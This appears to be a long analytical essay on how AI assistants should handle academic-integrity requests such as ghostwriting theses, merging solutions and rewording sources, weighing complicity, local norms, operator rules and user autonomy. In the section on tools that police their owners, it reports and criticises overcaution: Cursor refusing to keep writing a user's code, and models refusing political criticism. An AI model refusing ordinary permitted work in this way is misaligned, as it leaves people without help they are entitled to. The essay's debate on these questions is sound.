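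Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows how they interact. A helper with no responsibility deserves no blame, because RF multiplies everything else. A helper who doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose can still deserve some, because the first term remains when SP is zero. An assistant could therefore deserve some blame even if it doesn't want anyone to deceive an examiner. According to *Causeless complicity* (Kutz, 2007), criminal law in Britain and the Commonwealth required only that helpers know their acts will tend to aid a crime, whereas the dominant American rule required that they act with the purpose of aiding it.

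Suppose the doctoral student says that the examiners will take the chapter for unaided work. The assistant then knows what it is contributing to, and its contribution is very large, because the chapter itself misleads the examiners. The student still has to submit the chapter and could change their mind, which somewhat reduces the assistant's share in the wrong. If the student asks only for a chapter on soil chemistry, the assistant does not know that the examiners will be misled, although Lepora and Goodin also count what a helper should have known. The minister's speech misleads nobody, so there is no wrong to share in.

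When the freelance writer in Nairobi asks for an essay, the assistant is one step further from the deception because it helps a writer who helps a client. That distance is a weak excuse if the writer has explained the arrangement and the client submits the essay to the university unchanged.

The assistant's defenders may say that the student would otherwise get the chapter from another tool. Philosophers disagree about how much such replaceability matters:

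- For Lepora and Goodin, it reduces blame without removing it. A contribution is essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation. Help that was necessary only in some of those situations, like that of a backup assassin, still counts for something.
- For Kutz, it doesn't affect whether the helper is an accomplice, because a potential contribution is enough. Someone who gives a burglar a spare set of tools is complicit even if the burglar never needs them. In an Alabama case from 1894, Judge Tally tried to stop a telegraph operator from delivering a warning to a man whom Tally's brothers-in-law meant to kill. The court held that such help made a person guilty even if nobody could show that the victim would have used the chance to escape.
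- Gardner does require a causal contribution, but rejects the arms dealer's defence that somebody else would have sold the weapons. Dealers can justify their own sales by the sales they prevented only if they sold in order to prevent them.

Under Gardner's test, an AI company cannot excuse ghostwriting a thesis by pointing to rival chatbots. It might point to commercial cheating services, some of which blackmail their customers, but only if its real reason for helping was to protect students from them. Even then, Lepora and Goodin would still consider the help an evil, though a lesser one.

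It is also hard to blame one student for the harm to degrees, because no single essay makes a degree worthless. Guest writes that nobody else is harmed when one student fails to learn something, but warns of the damage if everybody cheats. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues that people are to blame for collective harms in which they knowingly participate, even if their own contribution had no effect. If Lawson is right, a student who cheats is to blame however little one essay matters. An AI company that knowingly supplied such essays to thousands of students would have even less of an excuse.

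All these accounts assume that the helper can be responsible, which is doubtful for an AI system. If an assistant can't be responsible, the argument applies to the company that decides how it behaves. The company knows that some users will submit generated essays dishonestly, but not which ones. A pen manufacturer knows something similar about its customers, but its product doesn't produce the text they submit.

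People may judge machines more leniently than humans. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants held AI advisers less responsible than human advisers when someone followed their advice and acted selfishly. Participants punished the selfish behaviour about equally whether the advice came from an AI or a human. The finding about responsibility was exploratory, and it concerned advice, whereas an assistant that writes a thesis chapter does the work itself.

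The argument from complicity is strongest when everyone agrees that the user is doing something wrong, but it cannot establish that they are. If an instructor allows joint answers, an assistant that merges two solutions is not complicit in any wrongdoing, so one would have to know the instructor's rule before blaming the assistant.

### A thin standard

A source reworded without a citation, like a merged solution, deceives some assessors and not others. If the assignment is to summarise a set chapter, the lecturer already knows where the ideas come from, so a missing citation doesn't mislead them about that, though they may still be misled about who wrote the summary. In a research essay, the same uncited paragraph would lead the reader to credit the student with someone else's ideas. A universal rule requiring citations would be too strict for the summary, whether or not critics are right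 that such rules are Western conventions.

Guest's example of collusion has the same difficulty. As an undergraduate, Guest was shocked to find computer science students sharing a tool that one of them had written to test their assignment code. Guest now classifies this as collusion. Sharing the tool deceived the assessor only if the assignment was meant to show that each student could write the tests as well as the program.

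Someone who wants one standard everywhere can reply by asking for less. Fishman (2009), in *"We know it when we see it" is not good enough*, acknowledged that academics had no agreed definition of plagiarism and proposed one with five conditions. A person plagiarises when they:

1. use words, ideas or other work
2. that come from another identifiable person or source
3. without attributing them to that source
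4. where there is a "legitimate expectation of original authorship"
5. to obtain a benefit, which need not be money.

Fishman rejects the comparison between plagiarism and theft because the original author usually still has the words, and may have shared them willingly. Fishman separates plagiarism from copyright infringement, and doubts that it is fraud in the legal sense, because the teacher loses no money. Fishman considers it harmful because students ask for recognition of benefits they never gained from doing the work. One can therefore accept the definition without agreeing with Williams and Courtney that cheating is fraud.

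This suggests that an assistant should not knowingly help someone misrepresent a text's authorship to a reader who legitimately relies on knowing who wrote it. This narrow standard doesn't regulate citation styles, proofreading or group work as such.

This standard gives clear answers about ghostwriting. The assistant should not write the thesis chapter if the student has said it will go to the examiners as unaided work. It may write the minister's speech, and Fishman included the fourth condition partly to keep speech-writing out of the definition. It should also refuse the freelance writer in Nairobi who says a client will submit the essay for assessment. The writer's consent makes no difference, and the assistant doesn't have to choose between Kenyan and Australian norms, because the university is relying on the client's authorship wherever the writer lives.

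The thin standard gives less definite answers to the other two requests. If the students declare their joint work, they misrepresent nothing, so the assistant may merge their solutions even if Carnegie Mellon would punish them for collaborating without permission. If they intend to hide it, the answer depends on whether the grader expects individual work. Rewording a source also depends on the reader's expectations, but the assistant could easily offer to add a citation, wherever the student is enrolled. Fishman points out that naming the source turns unauthorised taking into standard professional practice. Some teachers would still object to close paraphrase, however, and a citation would not reveal that the assistant had done the rewording.

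The word "legitimate" also makes the standard depend on local norms again. People would disagree about whether an instructor's unstated expectation that students work without AI is legitimate. This matters little for a doctoral thesis that a student declares to be unaided, because the assistant knows from the declaration what the examiners will believe, but it matters a great deal for homework. There, the same standard can require an assistant to help one student and refuse another who sends an identical request.

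## The case for following local norms within limits

The instructor decides what an assignment is for, and therefore which kinds of help would defeat its purpose. If an instructor at Harvard allows joint answers, an assistant that refuses to merge two students' solutions because merging is cheating is mistaken about the rules. An assistant that applied Harvard's default at Carnegie Mellon would make the opposite mistake, treating forbidden collaboration as allowed, and its users could face a misconduct charge.

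This argument covers rules that institutions make for their own purposes, such as a university's decision that a problem set is for practice and not for testing individual skill. It doesn't extend to a university deciding on a hospital's behalf that a nurse's coursework doesn't matter.

Applying one collaboration rule worldwide also raises a question of authority, because a company in San Francisco would be making rules for universities in Dhaka and Lagos, whose staff and students had no say in them. *Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica and New Zealand, about common AI ethics values. The experts often accepted a value but gave it a different meaning, such as treating privacy as something a group holds together, and fairness as equity in access and representation more than equal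 outcomes. They also complained that outsiders design AI systems and introduce them without meaningful local input.

The interviews concerned AI ethics, not coursework, and 14 people can't represent 10 countries, so the study isn't evidence that integrity norms differ. But it suggests how a company could believe that people worldwide agreed on honesty when they agreed only on the word.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, make a more general case against a single standard. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own capacity. They reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics given enough time and information, and prefer to treat an AI system's failures as behaviour inappropriate to its context. They also argue that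 people can't easily tell which of their own rules are essential to cooperation and which are arbitrary, because a community punishes breaches of both. AI company staff have the same difficulty, so an employee who learned at university that showing a classmate your code is cheating may take that rule for a basic principle of honesty.

### Integrative social contracts theory

Some local norms are bad, so anyone who defers to them needs a way to tell which ones deserve it. The business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee worked on this problem for multinational companies, whose staff face conflicting norms on matters such as bribery and workplace safety. Their integrative social contracts theory, described in *Precis for Ties that Bind* (Donaldson and Dunfee, 2000), combines the unspoken understandings that bind companies and industries into moral communities with a universal contract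 that takes precedence over them.

Donaldson and Dunfee's universal contract is a thought experiment in which everyone in the world agrees on ground rules for economic life. These people want to keep their deepest moral convictions, but they also want to be free to join communities with different rules. Nobody can work out the right rules for a community without knowing a lot about it, so they leave each community some "moral free space" to set its own norms.

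The agreements within communities are real, though often informal. A norm counts as authentic, meaning it is really the community's own, if most members follow it and members have the right to speak up about it (voice) and to leave (exit). Without these rights, people might obey only out of fear.

An authentic norm binds a community's members unless it conflicts with a hypernorm, a principle basic enough to judge every community's norms. Hypernorms come in three kinds. Procedural ones protect voice and exit, structural ones support institutions such as property and fair treatment under the law, and substantive ones state basic ideas of right and good. Scherer (2015), in *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?*, sets out Donaldson and Dunfee's checklist for finding them. The checklist has eleven types of supporting evidence, including widespread consensus, agreement with major religions and philosophies,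 the backing of professional communities, and the laws of many countries, and three types of counterevidence, including evidence for an incompatible principle.

Authentic norms from different communities can still conflict, and for these cases Donaldson and Dunfee offer six priority rules, shortened here:

1. If a transaction takes place within one community and doesn't seriously harm anyone outside it, that community's norms govern.
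2. If the communities already have a way to resolve such conflicts, use it, unless it would seriously harm others.
3. The larger or more global the community behind a norm, the more weight the norm gets.
4. Norms that are essential to the economic environment of the transaction outrank norms that could damage it.
5. If several norms conflict, look for patterns of consistency among them.
6. Precise norms ordinarily outrank vague ones.

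### Merging two solutions under the theory

Suppose the two students who want to merge their solutions attend Carnegie Mellon, where the default is individual work, and the assignment sheet doesn't mention group work.

This default may not be authentic, because authenticity depends on what people do as well as on what the policy says. Students outnumber teachers in almost every course, so if authenticity were decided by head count, students could abolish a rule against merging answers if most of them broke it. Donaldson and Dunfee's defenders could reply that students who break a particular rule still accept that instructors set the rules, and that this more general norm is the authentic one. The reply is plausible at a university, where students can question a rule, drop the course or, with some difficulty, transfer. It is weaker at a school, because a 14-year-old who must attend by law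 cannot realistically leave. The authority of a school's rules therefore needs some other basis, such as the school's duty to educate.

The next step is to check the default against hypernorms. Neither "students may work together" nor "students must work alone" looks like one, because respectable universities support both and evidence for one is evidence against the other, so group work falls within the free space. "Do not mislead the person who assesses your work" is a better candidate. Honesty is among both ICAI's values and the European ministers', and major religions and philosophies generally condemn deceit. Even so, the checklist leaves room for argument. Scherer points out that Donaldson and Dunfee declined to apply truth-telling as a hypernorm to market researchers who hide that a firm has hired them. A student could ask why homework doesn't deserve a similar exception.

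If the default passes both tests, the assistant should not merge the solutions at Carnegie Mellon until the instructor agrees, but it should merge them at Harvard, where students may collaborate unless told otherwise.

If the instructor departs from the university's default, the course's rule should take priority. Both universities let the instructor change the default, and under the second priority rule, people should use existing arrangements of this kind. The third rule, taken alone, would favour the university because it is the larger community.

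Scherer's main criticism is that the checklist can't justify a hypernorm. Donaldson and Dunfee don't explain why there are eleven types of evidence, how to weigh them, or why agreement among powerful institutions should count at all. Such agreement may result from "power games". For example, under the checklist, the spread of ICAI's values from North America to Sri Lanka would count as convergence, but it could just as well reflect the influence of North American universities. Scherer proposes that people instead test norms by arguing about them under fair procedures. Dunfee later conceded that some people had "nontrivial difficulties in identifying hypernorms", and Donaldson conceded that he and Dunfee had neglected public dialogue.

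This criticism weakens the case for a long list of hypernorms more than the case for a ban on misleading assessors, which can be defended without counting how many religions or ministries endorse it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning AI with standards that people with different values could agree on under fair conditions. Examiners and classmates who did their own work would be unlikely to agree to a practice of misleading examiners, but all of them could probably agree to follow their course's rule.

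### Wong's pluralism

Donaldson and Dunfee reject relativism, but the philosopher David Wong accepts a limited form of it, which would give local norms a deeper justification. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, he opposes universalism, the view that there is a single true or most justified morality. His earlier book, *Natural Moralities*, defends "pluralistic relativism", the view that several moralities can be true but human nature limits which ones.

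Wong starts from disagreements in which people recognise that the other side is reasonable and become less sure that they alone are right. The two sides often hold the same values but rank them differently. Wong then argues that the function of morality is to sustain cooperation and help individuals flourish. Facts about people limit how a morality can do this. For example, people are partly selfish, so every adequate morality needs some norm of returning good for good. But these facts don't determine a complete morality, so groups have to settle the rest, and what is right for their members depends partly on what they settle.

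Wong's book, discussed in New Books Network's *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, compares traditions that prize relationships and community with traditions that prize personal autonomy and rights. Two courses might assign the same problem set. In one, most people think it shameful to leave a struggling friend without help, and the instructor accepts joint answers. In the other, people care more about each student's independence. Wong could say that both groups value loyalty and independent work but rank them differently, and that neither group is mistaken.

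The review of *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises the book but objects that universalists can also accept that one principle has different results in different circumstances. For instance, a ban on misleading assessors allows students to combine their work without disclosing it only where the assessor expects them to work together. Wong answers that some differences come from how a group ranks its values, not just from its circumstances.

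A universalist and a follower of Wong would usually both tell an assistant to find out what the course allows. This strengthens the argument for local norms, because an AI company can accept it without taking a position on whether morality is relative.

### Which locality counts

A local norm may come from a country, an institution, a discipline, a course or an operator's service, and one student can be subject to all of them. Suppose a UC Davis student goes home to Seoul for the summer and takes an online programming course. UC Davis tells students to work alone when in doubt, but the course instructor encourages them to work in pairs. Professional programmers routinely share code, and the maker of the student's tutoring app has told the assistant to give only hints.

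The student may not even be allowed to use the university's own assistant. UC Davis' *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services* require users to confirm that they are not based in South Korea, resident there or otherwise subject to its privacy laws. The clause is about privacy, not integrity, but it shows how the rules where a student lives can conflict with the rules where they are enrolled.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Ethical Inspiration for Marketing Managers* notes that integrative social contracts theory emphasises professional norms, which develop from practitioners' daily experience. A discipline's professional norms are a good guide to professional work but a poor guide to coursework, because an exercise may be meant to test whether a student can write a program without the help a professional would use.

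The assessor's community has the best claim to set the norms for assessed work, because its members rely on the work and could be misled by it. An assistant should so follow the course's rule, within the university's limits. The student in Seoul may therefore work with a partner. South Korean customs about group work have no special authority over a Californian course, though the country's laws may still apply to the student. The tutoring app may give only hints, but that limits its service and doesn't make pair work dishonest.

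The same reasoning applies to the freelance writer in Nairobi. If the writer's colleagues and clients all regard selling essays as ordinary business, and any of them can object or leave, their norm could be authentic within that trade. But the essay will mislead a university in Melbourne, so under the first priority rule, the writer's community doesn't get to decide the matter. Following local norms here doesn't mean following the norms of the user's location.

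### The university as operator

A university that runs its own assistant is well placed to set the assistant's rules. It knows its own policies, answers to its students and staff, and can correct an instruction that causes trouble. It also has the means to set those rules, because AI companies' rules already rank operators, in this case the university, above users.

BYU, a university in Utah, has instructions of this kind. The assistant should offer explanations, examples and feedback, but not "completed work to submit as their own". It should fit its help to the goals of the assignment, ask for clarification when expectations are unclear, and respect institutional values. If still in doubt, it should pause, ask questions or limit its response. Given the request to merge two solutions, an assistant with these instructions would presumably ask what the instructor allows.

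BYU's instructions can't cover every course. An instructor might want students to submit a complete AI-written essay together with their criticism of it. The assistant is supposed to serve course requirements, which is a reason to write the essay, but it is also supposed to treat everything it produces as a learning aid and not a final submission. The instructor would need some way to tell the assistant about the exception.

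UC Davis's terms for OpenAI's services instead make users solely responsible for what they do with the output. Users may not break campus or university-wide policy, the law or OpenAI's usage policies, and UC Davis can refuse access to people who violate its policies. These terms are compatible with almost any course rule, but students have to know the rule and follow it. BYU's instructions can change what the assistant does even if the student has read no policy.

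Operators other than universities also have a claim to influence. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a system in which many bodies each hold partial authority. Users adjust their own AI within limits, while communities and app developers have a larger influence on what it treats as appropriate. A university that builds an assistant is both a community and a developer, whereas the maker of a homework app is only a developer and has no authority over any course.

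A disagreement between the operator and the assessor matters mainly when the operator wants the assistant to give more help than the assessor allows. A tutoring company that allows only hints may annoy a student whose instructor would permit more, but it misleads nobody.

### The essay business as operator

An essay-writing business could build a service on the same model. It could instruct the assistant to write finished coursework to each customer's brief, imitate the customer's earlier essays, and never mention assessment rules. The operator and the user would want the same thing, so ranking one above the other wouldn't help. The business would also know its customers well, and they could complain or go elsewhere. If local knowledge and consent within the service were enough, the assistant would have as much reason to follow this business's instructions as BYU's.

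An essay business's permission isn't enough, because the person the essay will mislead is outside the service. BYU can speak for the people who assess its students, but the essay business can speak only for itself and perhaps its customers. Under a reasonable rule, any operator could restrict help with assessed work, but only an operator with the assessor's authority could permit what the assessor has forbidden. OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty supports a similar result.

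The business could avoid this rule by saying that it publishes model answers for revision. Some companies do, so the instructions might pass Anthropic's test of a plausibly legitimate reason. The instruction to imitate a customer's style isn't conclusive on its own either, because an agency that writes speeches for ministers would give the same one. The two together are suspicious, since a revision guide doesn't need to sound like the student who reads it. A more careful business would leave out such clues, and then only the AI company could discover what it was selling, by investigating the business's account.

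### Norms that serve the powerful

Following local norms may also mean following the preferences of whoever is in charge. In *Social Contract Theory and Gender Discrimination*, Mayer and Cava (1995) examined what Donaldson and Dunfee's theory offered managers in countries hostile to gender equality. They found that the theory, as it then stood, contained no hypernorm against even the most blatant sex discrimination if local norms tolerated it.

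Suppose the head of a laboratory signs papers that junior researchers wrote, and one of those researchers asks an AI assistant to help draft the next paper. Everyone in the laboratory follows this local custom, but it benefits the head and misleads outside readers about who did the work. The junior researchers may be free to object in theory but depend on the head for their next contract.

Donaldson and Dunfee's conditions give some protection, because a norm that people are afraid to criticise isn't authentic, and one that misleads readers may violate a hypernorm. But an assistant that sees only the draft doesn't know whether the juniors can object without fear, so it may defer to a norm that doesn't meet those conditions.

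Defenders of local norms can add that an AI company is powerful too. If it replaced the laboratory's custom with its own rule, the juniors would have even less influence over the people making the rules. This is a good argument against a detailed worldwide code, but a weak one against protecting people from a few clear abuses. Leibo and colleagues also accept that coexistence depends on some widely held procedural norms and on condemning certain extreme acts.

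### Dissenters within a community

Even a fair majority can overlook the people who disagree with it. The Notre Dame review gives the example of a few Confucian families in the largely individualistic United States. If moral truth depends on the group's norms, the families' values seem to be mistaken simply because the families are outnumbered. Wong could answer that they also belong to the Confucian tradition, but then the norms of their two groups conflict. If each person's mix of groups produced its own moral truth, the theory would come close to leaving morality to the individual, which Wong wants to avoid.

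AI training can make this problem worse. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that averaging people's judgements hides minorities who disagree. The paper defines legitimate stakeholders as groups whose welfare, rights, institutional role, authority or accountability a decision materially affects. In the request to merge solutions, these include the two students, their classmates and the instructor. The definition does not settle which of them should prevail.

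Bao and colleagues also tested four models on 91 prompts they invented to expose failures in handling conflicting objectives, disagreement between stakeholders or missing information. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly. Prompts designed this way can't show how often models fail in ordinary use, but the result suggests that a model told to respect local norms may simply state the majority's view.

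One reply is that dissenters have reason to accept a decision if they could take part in making it. According to the Notre Dame review, this is probably not enough, because people don't usually hold their values on the grounds that a fair procedure produced them. That objection is serious for religious or family values, but less so for conventions such as Carnegie Mellon's default, which a student can have reason to follow even if they think it's foolish.

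An assistant can also respect the rule while helping people who want to change it. Wong holds that every adequate morality should include accommodation, which means trying to live peacefully with people who hold rival views, and to learn from them or compromise where possible. An assistant could help a student write a petition for a more generous collaboration policy. It could also draft an email asking the instructor for permission to merge the solutions, and merge them if the instructor agrees.

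## The case for leaving the decision to the user

An assistant that drafts the email to the instructor but won't merge the solutions until the instructor agrees still puts the course's rule above the student's judgment. It could instead let the student decide. If the assignment sheet doesn't mention merging, the student is better placed than the assistant to judge whether it's allowed. The student, unlike the assistant, accepted the university's rules by enrolling and will face the penalty if merging turns out to be forbidden. The student can also read the assignment sheet, which the assistant usually hasn't seen.

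The student's promise supports the claim that keeping it is the student's job, enforcing it is the university's, and neither is the assistant's. But it doesn't show that students may break rules when they like, because only the university could release them from the promise.

### Tools that police their owners

People tend to object when a general tool starts enforcing rules. In July 2022 a Chinese novelist complained that WPS, a popular word processor, had locked her out of a draft of more than a million words because it supposedly contained illegal content. Global Voices' *A Chinese office platform confirms that users’ files on its cloud server* (2022) quotes her asking who gave the company the right to check a private document and "decide on its fate". Other users then came forward, including a student whose term paper had disappeared. Caixin's *Kingsoft Word Processor Scandal Raises Awkward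 Questions for Cloud Firms* (2022) reports that the company denied censoring a draft on the writer's own hard drive, but said it had suspended the file because it suspected the file broke the law.

The WPS case is a strong argument against an assistant that reports students or withholds their own drafts, but a weaker one against an assistant that won't write for them. WPS locked a text that the novelist had already written, whereas a student whose assistant declines to write an essay loses nothing they had. The novelist also argued that the draft was her own affair because she had not shared or sold it, which a student can't say about an essay they are about to submit.

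Inquirer's *Coding AI refuses to write code, tells user to learn programming* (2025) describes a user's report that Cursor, an AI coding tool, stopped after about 800 lines of code for a racing game. Cursor said that continuing "would be completing your work" and that the user should develop the logic themselves. The user had apparently not mentioned a course or a teacher. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out that refusals embed moral judgments, and this one embedded a judgment about what a programmer ought to learn.

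### Control over what people write

Some defenders of the user worry more about who would make the rules. When OpenAI relaxed its policy on generating images in March 2025, Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, wrote that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, welcomed the remark, recalling that when only OpenAI had models worth using, it felt as if San Francisco's values were being pushed on the entire world.

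FIRE, an American free speech organisation, warns that blocking speech before anyone has produced it could let powerful companies and politicians use AI for censorship. But FIRE accepts laws against using AI for fraud. A thesis chapter written to deceive examiners is at least close to fraud, so someone can share FIRE's worry and still want an assistant to refuse to write one.

Deferring to local rules can restrict speech too. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten commercial models to write political criticism and found that they were more than twice as likely to refuse when the targets were repressive leaders and governments (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*). The study didn't cover coursework, but institutions can also make bad rules. If a university treated showing an unfair exam paper to a journalist as misconduct, an assistant that always deferred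 to the university would help silence its students.

The argument from concentrated power has weakened because, as Willison notes, many more organisations now produce capable models. A student who gets a refusal from one can try another. Still, a few large companies supply most of the assistants people use, and their policies tend to change together.

### Putting the duty on the assessment

If assistants don't prevent cheating, somebody else has to, and several writers give that job to educators. Cowen (2025), in *Everyone's Using AI to Cheat at School. That's a Good Thing*, tells teachers to assume that their students have an "invisible, very high-quality helper". Mowshowitz is harsher in *Cheaters Gonna Cheat Cheat Cheat Cheat Cheat*, saying that teachers who still grade take-home essays that AI can write deserve the result. He recommends frequent in-person tests, work done in class, or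 new assignments in which students learn together with AI. Pomerantz (2026), in *Colleges Created the AI Cheating Problem*, resents reading AI-written work but thinks colleges should first ask why students hand it in.

This argument is good where the assessor can control the conditions, as in an exam. It works less well for a doctoral thesis, which nobody can write in a supervised room, although an oral examination can test whether the candidate understands it. Redesigning assessment also takes time and money. *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?* (Aylsworth and Castro, 2024) holds that instructors owe students worthwhile assignments and careful feedback, but acknowledges that many cannot provide them without more support.

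Even Mowshowitz doesn't leave everything to the user. The founder of a cheating startup hoped people would use its product on the LSAT and GRE, the admission tests for American law schools and graduate programmes. Mowshowitz calls anyone who enables this on a large scale "just a villain". Law schools rely on those scores to choose between applicants, so a test-taker who cheats can take a place from an applicant who had no say in the decision.

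### Three ways to defer

*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on AI and emotionally vulnerable users, argues that overly restrictive responses drive people away or teach them to get around the restrictions, while uncritical compliance abandons a duty of care. It criticizes developers for leaving the options in between largely unspecified. For academic work, an assistant can defer to the user in at least three ways. It can comply silently, comply and point out a rule that probably applies, or help according to the user's stated aims, so that a student who wants to learn to write gets different help from one who only wants to pass.

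| Request | Comply silently | Comply and mention a rule | Help by stated aims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge two students' solutions | Merges them | Merges them, and says that some courses require permission | Merges them if the students want a clean copy; if they are revising for an exam, compares the two methods first |
| Reword a source without citing it | Rewords it | Rewords it, and says that readers usually expect a citation | Rewords it for someone's private notes; helps a student who wants to learn paraphrase to write their own version |
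| Write a thesis chapter, or a minister's speech | Writes both | Writes both, and tells the doctoral student that examiners may expect unaided work | Writes the speech; coaches a student who wants to become a researcher, but writes the chapter for one who only wants the degree |
| Write an essay for a client in Melbourne | Writes it | Writes it, and says that the client's university probably forbids this | Writes it, since the freelance writer wants to be paid |

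Mentioning a rule helps people who don't know it, and the others only have to read an extra sentence. Veletsianos (2025), in *ChatGPT helpful suggestions a design problem*, suggests a stronger version, in which the assistant says that a request would reduce the user's own writing practice and asks "continue anyway?" before drafting anything. This is modelled on Twitter's prompt asking people whether they really wanted to share an article they hadn't opened. Too many such prompts become nagging. In *Product feedback about unsolicited advice*, on OpenAI's forum, a user with a medical worry describes having to argue with ChatGPT at length before it would do a simple drafting task. That is one person's complaint, but a short note after the finished text would have avoided the argument.

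An assistant takes users more seriously when it helps according to their stated aims, because a request is only part of what a person wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences often derive from values, which can take priority over an immediate request. People may need to work out what those values imply. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), preferences in new situations form through reflection, and a dialogue can help people express them. An assistant could ask a student at the start of term what they hope to get from a course, and use the answer to guide its help for the rest of the course.

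None of these approaches would stop the freelance writer's essay, though, not even the one that pays most attention to the user's aims.

### Tonight's request and the student's own goals

Suppose a student tells the assistant in September that they want to become a good writer. In November, at two in the morning with an essay due at nine, they ask it to write the whole thing. Refusing for the student's own good would be paternalism. John Stuart Mill, whom Aylsworth and Castro quote, thought a sensible person's way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", even if someone else could arrange it better. But the goal of becoming a good writer and the request for a finished essay are both the student's own.

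*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes revealed preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from informed preferences, which they would have if they understood the situation and thought clearly. Gabriel sees no clear reason to give revealed preferences authority, since people sometimes prefer things that harm them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls the balance between short-term wishes and long-term well-being one of the most important open questions in designing assistants.

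Students may also misunderstand the trade-off between homework and exam scores. One Useful Thing's *Post-Apocalyptic Education* quotes researchers at Rutgers who saw no reason to believe that students knew their homework strategy was lowering their exam scores. The students sensibly assumed that whatever raised their homework scores would also raise their exam scores. This is a good reason for an assistant to tell students about the effect, but a weaker reason to refuse to help once they know.

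*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) allows that paternalism can sometimes be justified, but only if the helper knows what the person would have chosen by their own values had they been well informed and able to think it through. Such cases are probably rare, and the paper warns against designing AI systems to act this way in general. The student's statement in September is some evidence of their considered values, but the assistant can't tell from it whether a parent has since fallen ill or the student has decided that another course matters more.

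It is also hard to say which preferences count as considered. Philosophers often describe them as the ones a person would have with full information, enough time and no pressure. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that these conditions themselves reflect meta-preferences, which are preferences about which of one's preferences should take priority. Mowshowitz discusses a finance student, Wendy, who enjoys planning essays but lets AI do it because "she'd rather get good grades". She writes the sentences herself because she considers copying and pasting to be cheating. An assistant would have little basis for insisting that her enjoyment of planning reflects her more authentic wish.

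One way to avoid guessing is to ask whether the person approves afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines a measure of this:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

Here τ is the whole course of events, including the help and its consequences, θ_T is what the person prefers at a later time T, and D_refl is how far they then endorse what happened. D_refl depends heavily on T. The student may be grateful for the essay on the morning of the deadline, but five years later, in a job that requires clear reports, they may wish the assistant had refused. The help may also have changed the preferences they use to judge it. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities can become reconciled to having few. Similarly, a student who never learned to write well might not miss the skill.

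Aylsworth and Castro argue that students have a duty to themselves to write their own humanities papers, because this develops the ability to reflect on what is worth wanting. They compare a student who outsources a paper with someone who has decided to swim twice a week but stays in bed because they don't feel like going. They also draw on the philosopher Paul Schofield, who holds that people who neglect their abilities wrong their future selves and can't consent on those selves' behalf. If that is right, the student's permission doesn't settle whether an assistant should write the paper.

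But a duty to oneself doesn't automatically give anyone else the authority to enforce it. Aylsworth and Castro favour banning chatbots for some assignments, but they want instructors to impose the ban. They see value in "practicing the hard, uncomfortable work of self-governance by yourself", even if chatbots did set limits. *AI, Writing, and Work* similarly says that a student who never had the option of using AI "has learned only to comply".

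A student could also commit in advance to a limit on the assistant's help. Under OpenAI's current rules, a later message replaces an earlier one from the same user, so a request at two in the morning would override a limit set in September. An assistant could instead let the student decide in September how hard the limit should be to lift, perhaps by requiring a day's delay. This would hold the student to their own plan without requiring the assistant to decide which of their wishes was the real one.

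### The assessor and the classmates

These arguments don't justify helping a user deceive an examiner, because refusing to do so protects other people and so isn't paternalistic. The examiner has not agreed to accept a ghostwritten chapter, and classmates who wrote their own work have not agreed to compete with one. If nobody notices the ghostwriting, the student avoids a penalty and the classmates bear the loss.

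A defender of the user can reply that the university has its own ways to protect these people, and that OpenAI is right to forbid its models to enforce morality. But an assistant can decline to take part without enforcing anything, just as a friend who won't write your essay avoids sharing in the deception without policing you. The user's authority is therefore strongest over private notes, practice problems and ungraded drafts, where any harm would fall mostly on the user.

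### Children

Paternalism needs less justification when the user is 12, because a child is less able to foresee how years of outsourced homework would harm them. Aylsworth and Castro extend their argument to high school, but they address it mainly to undergraduates, who have just become old enough to make major decisions without their parents.

Parents, as well as schools, have some authority over how children do their homework. Mowshowitz reports that one school justified homework as practice for doing more homework later, and he would rather have children use AI than do homework for that reason. Parents can reasonably judge that an exercise is worthless to their child, but they have less standing to approve of misleading the teacher, who may use the homework to decide which pupils need help. So an assistant has good reason to start with hints even when young children ask for answers, and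 to give them more control as they get older.

### When everyone gets the same help

A single student's choice changes little, but an assistant makes the same choice available to millions of people. An essay in The Argument, an online magazine, suggests that friction used to keep cheating manageable. Someone who wanted a ready-made essay had to find a writer, pay and wait. The essay cites a Pew survey in which almost 60% of American teenagers believed that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. The survey measured beliefs, not actual cheating, but such beliefs can be enough to change a norm, because a student who thinks everyone else has help may feel foolish for working alone.

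Cowen expected competitive pressure to spread essay outsourcing to virtually everyone as norms weakened. If so, users' choices are less free than they look. Each student might prefer a class in which nobody outsources essays, but still outsource their own because the others do. In that case, letting each student decide separately wouldn't produce the outcome they would choose together.

Defenders of user choice reply that norms should change when tools do, and that a company that refused to help would also influence those norms. This is persuasive for help with spelling, and perhaps with outlines, but less so for deception, because a class in which everyone secretly submits generated essays has not agreed on a new norm. If the students and instructor openly agreed to allow generated essays, submitting one would not be deceptive.

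### Editors, tutors, translators and speechwriters

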